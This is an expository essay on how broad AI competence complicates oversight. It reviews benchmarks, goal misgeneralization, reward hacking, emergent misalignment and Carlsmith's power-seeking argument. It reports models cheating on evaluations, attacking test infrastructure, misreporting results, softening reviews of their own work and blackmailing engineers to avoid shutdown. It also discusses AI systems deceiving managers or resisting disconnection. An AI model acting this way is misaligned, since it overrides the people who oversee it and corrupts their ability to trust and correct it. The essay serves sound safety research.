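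A single zero score would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% with this floor but would be about 39% with a floor of 1%, though hardly any memory test could distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of 1%. The measure is good at flagging an uneven profile, but its exact value means little when a domain score is zero.

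*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by not combining domains. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also lists problem solving and social cognition, which each draw on several of the basic faculties.

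Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a range of independently audited tasks for each faculty, none of which developers have seen. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, for each faculty, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms. On this scheme, a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work.

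The framework is still a plan, and Burnell and colleagues present only hypothetical profiles. They find existing tests too weak, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The lack of good metacognition tests matters particularly for oversight, because an agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can ask for help.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its tools. An agent with a searchable file of notes might do well on memory tests even if its model retains nothing by itself. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it. They also expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that people lack, which no list based on human psychology would include.

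### Mistakes on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures how reliably models do easy things, whereas most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do. The researchers collected examples of models making elementary mistakes, which people had posted on social media, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question requires a model to count the mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

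A question was kept only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Variants were then written with different names, wording or layout. Four people attempted each original question without tools, and it was kept only if at least three solved it. After further checks, 136 families of four closely related questions remained, 544 questions in all. Eighteen models then answered every question six times, also without tools.

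The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter measure is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly in four runs each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. Small differences on single tries become larger on the stricter measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the former and 29.4 points on the latter.

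Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI judge classified the errors, and a second AI judge put the share at 72%. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, which explains only part of that share. Extra reasoning barely helps with vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions and by 3 points on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a detail changed in the question and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

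These results don't show that people are more reliable than models. On the original questions that stayed in the exam, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested people on 16 answers in a row. Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions because models had got them wrong.

People and models find different questions hard, however. People were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%), while the models' accuracy on these was 98% and 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). The human figures cover a larger set of questions than the model figures, so only the order of the categories is comparable, but the five models used in writing the exam showed the same order on the larger set. Within the exam, models did no better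 on questions that all four people solved (89%) than on those that three solved (93%).

### Speed, copies and memory

Some of the differences that matter most to an overseer would not appear in any test profile. One is speed, which Burnell and colleagues treat separately from the ten faculties, partly because a company can often increase it by buying better hardware. The speed domain in the older ten-domain score combines reading and writing with reaction time and moving a mouse pointer, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3 out of 10 although they write faster than any typist. An agent that fast can take hundreds of actions while a reviewer is still reading about the first few.

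Developers can also copy an agent. Training a model is expensive, but running another copy takes only computing time. If a firm runs a thousand copies of one model, they all have the same habits, so they are less likely to catch each other's mistakes than a thousand accountants with different habits would be.

The repeated runs in Humanity's First Exam indicate how much copies of a model share errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8%. If its errors were random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed in all six runs. A majority vote among copies would remove many of the occasional errors but none of these consistent ones.

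Models from different companies share errors too. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A second opinion from a rival company's model is therefore less reliable than it appears, which matters when AI systems oversee other AI systems. People also share errors. When a question concerned an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

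Agents' memory also differs from human memory. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever an agent remembers from one day to the next is text that the surrounding program saves and shows to it again. A developer can delete that text, edit it, restore an old version or copy it to a thousand other agents. Unlike an employee's manager, a developer can also restart an agent many times from just before a bad decision to learn how often it makes the same decision and what changes it. But if someone clears the memory or starts a new copy without it, any correction saved there is lost and the agent is likely to repeat the mistake.

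### Success at a hard task as evidence

Human abilities correlate, so employers can safely trust a person who does difficult work well to handle the easy parts. A chemist who can design a new synthesis can almost certainly read the label on a bottle. Language models' scores correlate too, but that doesn't mean a particular model that does hard tasks well will also do easy ones well, and Humanity's First Exam gives direct evidence against assuming so. Kelly and colleagues contrast the mistakes models made on their exam with a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis from the same month.

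The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls the use of human ability tests to benchmark AI "fundamentally misleading". This criticism is fair when people use a score to infer abilities the test didn't measure, as they normally do with human exam results, but it is too strong when the test covers the exact task the agent will do.

An overseer could cope with gaps in an agent's abilities if their locations were known. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which the locations are unknown. Tasks lie along a line. The AI system has the right answer at some points and estimates the answers in between, with the largest errors in the middle of wide gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 meters long. The average span is 5 meters, but long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so a person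 at a random point along it is on a span that averages 6.8 meters. If the points with right answers are placed at random, the gap that a user's task falls into is, on average, twice as wide as the average gap.

So a test that gives each gap equal weight makes the system look safer than its users will find it. A test that samples from the users' own work avoids this bias, which is a good reason to prefer it. In Gans's model, users who can see the supports gain a great deal, because they can limit their use to the short gaps, and this makes even a system too unreliable for blind use worth having. But users have to learn from experience where the supports are, which is slow when tasks can differ in many ways, so an agent's breadth makes oversight harder. A company can learn an agent's weak spots within weeks if it uses the agent only to process invoices, but may never finish learning them if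 it uses the agent for everything.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Another difficulty is that overseers can't fully predict what an agent will do when it is better than they are at a task. A club player who watches a top chess program play a beginner can be almost certain that the program will win, but can't predict its moves. Anyone who could predict all of them could play just as well by making the predicted moves. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this "Vingean uncertainty" after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who discussed how hard it is to write characters smarter than their author.

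The spectator is confident about the result because they know that the program is trying to win and that it plays better than its opponent. If the program were trying to make the game last as long as possible, the same skill would produce a different result. An overseer of a general agent may be unsure of both its goal and its ability, because the goal may differ slightly from the intended one and the agent excels at only some parts of its work.

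Because agents' abilities are uneven, their surprising actions are hard to interpret. If a top chess program gives up its queen for no visible reason, a spectator can assume there is a good one. If a coding agent deletes half of a working program, it may have found a much simpler design, or it may have made a mistake that a junior engineer would have avoided. The result of a chess game shows within hours whether the move was good, but the effects of a bad design decision can take months to appear. Most work has no reliable check on the finished product, but where one exists, the overseer does not need to predict or even understand the agent's actions. For example, a proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician would have thought of.

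In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that as AI surpasses people in more and more respects, it is "becoming increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is". Pachocki adds that AI doesn't have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous, only enough of them. In a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz applies this to AI research, where a system could improve itself, including in its weak areas, without first surpassing people at everything. A low score in one domain is therefore little reason to feel reassured about the others.

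### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

All of this might be temporary. If developers keep fixing the weak spots, agents could end up at least as good as people across the board, and then success at hard tasks would once again imply success at easy ones. The exam's results give this view some support. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, scored 54.2% on the strict measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. The difference between strict scores on mathematical and symbolic questions and on vision has also narrowed at all three companies:

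| Model | Mathematical and symbolic | Vision | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 21.1% | 59.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 69.9% | 27.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 18.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8.1 |

The narrowing is less clear in failure rates, which have fallen a lot but have not clearly become more even. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was 3.5 times as high on vision as on mathematical questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is almost 6 times as high. For the Google models the ratio rose from about 4 to 12, and for the Anthropic models it stayed a little above 2. These ratios are uncertain because the exam has only 40 mathematical families and the best models fail very few of them.

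Gans predicts roughly this pattern. Doubling the number of supports shortens the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance. However, the prediction depends on new knowledge arriving evenly, and developers can choose to work on the widest gaps. GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate on vision is less than half of GPT-6 Astra's, so developers can evidently improve the weak spots.

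The choice of questions also affects the trend. Questions were chosen partly based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes, so its scores are lower than they would be on a neutral set. GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes were not used, which makes its 54.2% a fairer starting point. More importantly, the exam consists of weaknesses that people had found by the summer of 2026, so it would miss any that are specific to later models. Kelly and colleagues recommend continually updating such exams for similar reasons. The exam also leaves out long-term memory and tool use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) still describes the performance of the company's research agents as uneven.

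The best models are quickly losing the weaknesses that people know about. That helps users but makes the remaining weaknesses harder to find. A reviewer who checks 50 of an agent's answers at random has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes if the agent gets 2% of its answers wrong, and a 90% chance if it gets 0.2% wrong.

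## Whether good behaviour generalizes as widely as competence

An agent that miscounts the mugs in a picture has tried to do its task and failed, but an agent can also skilfully achieve something its developers never wanted. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely rather than installing a goal directly, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour in every situation that training included. Those goals lead to different behaviour only in new situations, which a general agent encounters all the time.

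### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same points in every training level, so nothing in the training favored the intended goal.

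This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit, in a new situation, of a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. An agent that merely blunders about in a new situation doesn't qualify, and Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to tell the two cases apart. Let $\tau$ be the agent's path through a level, and compare how well two kinds of explanation predict it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

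The first sum covers possible goals $R$, each weighted by its prior plausibility $\eta(R)$. The second covers "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules of behaviour with no goal. If the agent earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two sums on average, the agent is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues calculated both sums for a small grid world. For the CoinRun agent, they relied on further experiments, which supported "move right" over rival explanations such as "move to the wall".

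The agent ignores the coin completely, but this is easy to miss because a player running right often hits it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations improved its results, but when the decision to ask depended on its internal state, it asked only after making a mistake.

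Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But someone has to know which feature to vary. The original training levels already differed in their layouts and obstacles, but that variety didn't help because the coin's position never changed.

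Training sometimes leaves the goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the line. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because the training didn't establish whether the goal was to find yellow things or lines.

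Each new tool or kind of task adds situations in which the goal an agent was trained on and the goal its developers intended can lead to different actions. Suppose a company trains an agent to keep its software passing a set of tests. While the agent can edit only the program, making the tests pass and making the program work require much the same edits. If it can also edit the tests, it could make them pass without making the program work. If it has an email account, it could also persuade a colleague to switch the tests off. Combining tools can add more such situations. If each of 100 new kinds of task had an independent 1% chance of separating the two goals, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%.

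Real tasks are not independent, and developers train agents on a great many of them. This broad training helps by removing some ambiguities, as the randomly placed coins did. The trouble comes when agents are used for tasks that their training did not cover, and a general agent is valuable largely because people can give it such work.

### When the score itself is wrong

In CoinRun the reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. In reward hacking, the agent gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, and the scoring is at least partly at fault. If an agent is rewarded for passing tests and can edit them, training that works exactly as designed makes it more likely to edit the tests. More variety in the training tasks does not fix this if the extra tasks also have faulty scoring, and a developer who trains an agent on thousands of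 automatically graded tasks has to get thousands of graders right.

Testers see the same conduct in finished models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against the rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine that ran the test. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

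AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive anyone. A model could take the same actions because it was gaming the score, pursuing a misgeneralized goal or misunderstanding the rules, and asking it doesn't settle which explanation is right. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

A bad habit produced by training in one kind of work can also appear in quite different work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that write persuasive reports of things they have not achieved. When such an agent asks other agents to review its work, it sometimes words the instructions in a way that makes the review much less critical. The essay tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to play down problems. If that is right, the agents' habit of flattering their own work spread to how they instruct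 other agents once they could delegate.

### The argument that competence generalizes further

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) contains an early version of a more general worry. Ngo expects the most capable AI systems to get their abilities by generalizing, since nobody can let a system practise running a company millions of times. Goals that a system acquired in training would have to generalize as well, and might do so in ways that nobody wanted. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the worry its sharpest form in a 2022 essay about what he called the "sharp left turn". The argument runs roughly as follows:

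1. Training shapes conduct in the situations it includes. Many different goals would produce the same good conduct there.
2. Skills have a common core. Ways of reasoning and planning that work in one field tend to work in others, so a system that learns them can become competent in fields where it had no training.
3. The world corrects false beliefs and bad plans, because a bridge designed with the wrong physics falls down. It does not correct goals in this way. A system with the wrong goal can predict and plan as well as one with the right goal.
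4. So when a system's competence spreads to new fields, nothing ensures that its good conduct spreads with it.
5. The spread may be quick, and may leave the system so capable that developers can no longer repair its goals afterwards.

Soares's main analogy is to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, and it produced an intelligence that people have used to master physics and medicine, far outside the conditions in which it evolved. But the "goal" of leaving many descendants did not carry over to these new conditions, where people use contraception to have fewer children.

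The first premise roughly describes how training works, and CoinRun illustrates it. Experience with language models supports part of the second, though their weak spots show that the common core has gaps. The third seems right about goals in the abstract, but developers train conduct, and some bad conduct does get corrected when customers complain or auditors find missing money. That correction works only on misconduct that someone detects, so it could also favour agents that hide misconduct well.

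The fifth premise is the most speculative, and the word "sharp" depends on it. If competence spreads gradually, developers can notice failures of good conduct in a new field while they are still minor, and retrain the system. Even then, a difficulty would remain, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue, meaning that it could act against its overseers and get away with it. Developers can't safely use trial and error in those situations, so they have to train on situations where misconduct would fail and rely on the results carrying over to the dangerous ones.

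### Human concepts as a common source

The main reply is that a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of writing about promises, fairness, harm and what employers want before anyone trains it to behave well. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, started with no concepts and apparently never acquired one of a coin. Training a language model therefore only needs to connect its behaviour to concepts it already has. Those concepts should apply about as widely as its knowledge of chemistry, because both came from the same text.

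In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects to the evolutionary analogy. He argues that human abilities grew rapidly because people began to pass on what they learned in their own lifetimes, which natural selection could not transmit. In his view, AI training has no similar bottleneck to remove, since developers already train models directly on accumulated human knowledge.

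The reply is weakest where it assumes that a model that has a concept will act on it. A fraudster, for example, has to understand honesty. Human writing also contains many villains, a good many of them machines, so a model could generalize from those characters instead. The reply does show that a language model is much less likely to learn a wrong goal of the CoinRun kind, where the system has no notion of what its developers wanted. It doesn't settle which of the many characters in the training text a model will resemble when it does unfamiliar work.

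People who study current models closely disagree about how well this has gone. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent because the trouble predicted by the sharp left turn argument would arise mainly at levels of competence that models had not yet reached. Good behaviour today therefore can't refute the argument, although evidence on how behaviour spreads from one kind of task to another can make it more or less plausible.

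### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of open questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally bad in both cases, so the model had apparently learned from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

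Others have reproduced the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the trained model's internal activity along a direction corresponding to honesty, which they had extracted from the original model. The honesty score rose to between 74% and 80%, higher than before the bad training, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 20% and 25%. The training had changed the model's conduct even though the model still had something like a concept of honesty, so anyone making the reply from human concepts has to explain why a model that has such concepts would act on them.

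Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misconduct is broad but varies a good deal from question to question. The model's internal activity before the narrow training predicts part of this variation. The researchers also tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, looking for a version of the model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong example.

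Reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct in the same way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those ways worked. After the model learned to cheat, it also began attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats but left much of the misconduct in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks largely prevented the other misconduct, even though the model still cheated.

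These experiments show that conduct, like competence, can generalize very widely from a small amount of training. That is encouraging if good conduct spreads as readily as bad. It also gives developers of general agents a reason for care, because one faulty family of tasks among thousands could affect an agent's behaviour in all the others. The experiments don't demonstrate a sharp left turn, since the researchers changed the models' conduct through training, not by making them more capable.

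### Ethical advice compared with test-like cases

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied whether good conduct spreads too. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. The Anthropic team took an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and trained copies of it on different data. They then measured how often each copy chose blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime:

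| Additional training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of test-like cases in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| A similar amount of test-like cases in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of ethical advice to users | about 1% |

In the advice data, the person faces the dilemma and the AI system only talks it through with them. The system has no tools and no interests of its own at stake, so these data resemble the tests much less than the test-like cases do. Yet they worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The advice-trained model also did best overall on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct.

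Training on scenarios similar to the tests improved behaviour less than the test scores suggest. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way, and it then almost never chose blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this kind of training does harm, because it removes a warning sign and leaves most of the problem in place.

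The quality of the explanations mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. The misconduct rate was about 1% with that step and 19% without it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

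Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough while people used the models mainly for chatting, but it didn't cover work as an agent. In that work, they think, the model fell back on expectations from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test it misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model's competence had therefore carried over from chat to agent work more reliably than its good conduct. This fits the prediction of the sharp left turn argument, though on a small scale and with a remedy available.

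Researchers disagree about how widely the remedy works. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment in which models were trained on documents portraying AI systems as either aligned or misaligned. Models trained on the misaligned portrayals behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the two groups of models scored about the same. These results may not conflict with Anthropic's, because Kutasov and colleagues checked that their improvements survived reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, which would tend to reinforce good behaviour. Training in mathematics or coding, which makes up much of what developers do to extend an agent's abilities, has no such tendency.

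*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misconduct, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten kinds of misconduct already had public benchmarks. The methods generalized to new situations, but they may not reduce types of misconduct that nobody has yet described.

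Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so its later experience is valuable evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This is a judgment from inside the company, without a controlled experiment to support it, but it is more credible because Anthropic had every reason to hope for the opposite. It also fits the published results better than it first appears to, because *Teaching Claude Why* reports failures of generalization as well as successes and does not claim that its methods would stop a model from learning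 to hack rewards.

### Whether cheating falls as models improve

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of cheating for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using. A selection of the results:

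| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Newer models from the same company mostly cheat less. Claude's cheating rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is evidence against the idea that cheating must rise with ability. But Gray Swan ran each variant only five times, so the figures are imprecise, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios is also weak evidence of how widely a model cheats, because a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats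 4% of the time in each.

AISI compared several earlier models on its cybersecurity tasks and found no clear trend between capability and cheating. It concludes that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. The gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra fits that view, since both are recent models from large developers. If AISI is right, a fall in cheating reflects work that developers chose to do, and cheating could rise again when they add new kinds of training tasks whose scoring has new flaws.

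Instructions help, but they also generalize imperfectly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt. With no warning, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The strictest version, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more, and across the models cheating shifted from searching the web for the answer toward probing the systems that ran the test.

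Some of the improvement may be specific to tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt to say that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate, Fable 5.1's, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 exploited accidental flaws in a separate coding task that had no deliberate trap, and peralice's impression is that it does this about as often as Opus 5.5.

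The low rates are also accurate only if graders catch the cheating. Both AISI and NIST, the US standards agency, warn that more capable models may find new ways to cheat, and AISI treats its own figures as lower bounds. When peralice first read the few Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were convincing enough to suggest that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones Fable had reported.

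## How broad competence makes a wrong goal more dangerous

An agent that reports different numbers from the ones in its code has spoiled one piece of work. Whether a wrong goal does more harm than that depends largely on what else the agent can do. The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, could do nothing worse than lose points, because it could only run and jump.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an example with higher stakes. An AI system runs an electrical grid that serves two towns, but its goal is slightly wrong, and in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. This could badly hurt people in town B. Still, the failure is limited to the grid, and engineers who notice it can override or replace the system.

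Now suppose the system has the same wrong goal but can also write software, send email and reason about the people who run it. The harm could extend beyond the grid. The system could break into other computers and use their processing power to serve town A better. It could also persuade a manager that town B's complaints come from a faulty sensor, or prevent the engineers from disconnecting it.

Carlsmith compares a capable AI agent pursuing a wrong goal with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. Engineers usually protect a system by estimating how often each part fails and adding backups. This is much less effective when the failure comes from an agent that looks for ways around the backups.

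### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith limits the concern to AI systems with three properties:

1. Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best people at some task that brings real power when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
2. Agentic planning. It makes and carries out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world.
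3. Strategic awareness. Its model is broad and accurate enough to represent what it would gain from power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could work out as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people switching it off, and it would use the answers in its plans.

Advanced capability doesn't require generality. Carlsmith points out that a system skilled only at hacking could copy itself widely, and that one skilled only at science could design a virus. A specialized hacking system might well be more dangerous than a versatile but mediocre assistant. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a research project at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, set out to study this trade-off between breadth and capability.

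Planning doesn't require generality. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo and some self-driving cars as agentic planners. But AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. It can't represent its own off-switch, so it can't plan to avoid being switched off.

Strategic awareness is the condition that generality supplies most directly. A language model learns about off-switches, company hierarchies, computing costs and criminal law from the same text it learns chemistry from, so nobody has to add this knowledge on purpose. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. That view is hard to defend for agents that run engineering projects for days. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the precondition of situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI system and whether it is in training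 or in use. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when one line of the prompt mentioned a behaviour benchmark, which is at least a sign of something similar.

Generality also lets an agent combine skills. A system whose only skill is hacking fails when it finds no flaw in the software, but an agent that can also write a convincing email may get an employee to give it the password. If each of five unrelated methods had a 10% chance of getting past a safeguard, an agent that tried all five would succeed 41% of the time, provided its failed attempts didn't give it away.

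Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe requires more than these three conditions. People must also have strong reasons to build such systems, and systems that don't seek power must be much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look good enough to use. Some systems in use must then seek power in harmful ways, and the problem must grow until humanity permanently loses control. Carlsmith's personal estimate of the chance of all this by 2070 was first about 5%, which Carlsmith described as highly unstable. In 2022, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%.

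### Why different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom a few years later, that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's list of these goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to own every rare stamp can both do more with extra money, and neither is likely to succeed if someone switches it off, so the thesis doesn't need to assume a survival instinct.

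Carlsmith's version applies only to systems that meet the three conditions. If such a system sometimes makes plans to pursue a wrong goal, people should expect by default that it will also sometimes seek power in ways its designers did not intend. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. The grid system might plan cleverly to favour town A without ever considering taking power. Training might produce such systems, since developers penalize the power-seeking they see. But Carlsmith suspects that this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would need to understand the world well enough to know that power would help, and then ignore this every time.

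An OpenAI experiment with a simulated game of hide-and-seek shows the mechanism on a small scale. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the game's blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock them in place. This is modest evidence because the designers seem to have built the game to test whether agents would learn to use tools.

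Carlsmith argues that people's interest in power depends on how difficult or risky it is to get, in reply to the common objection that plenty of intelligent people show little interest in it. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Law, conscience and rivals of similar ability all hold people back from seeking power. A wider range of skills makes power easier to gain, so an agent that showed no interest in it while it could do only one job may start to seek it as its skills broaden.

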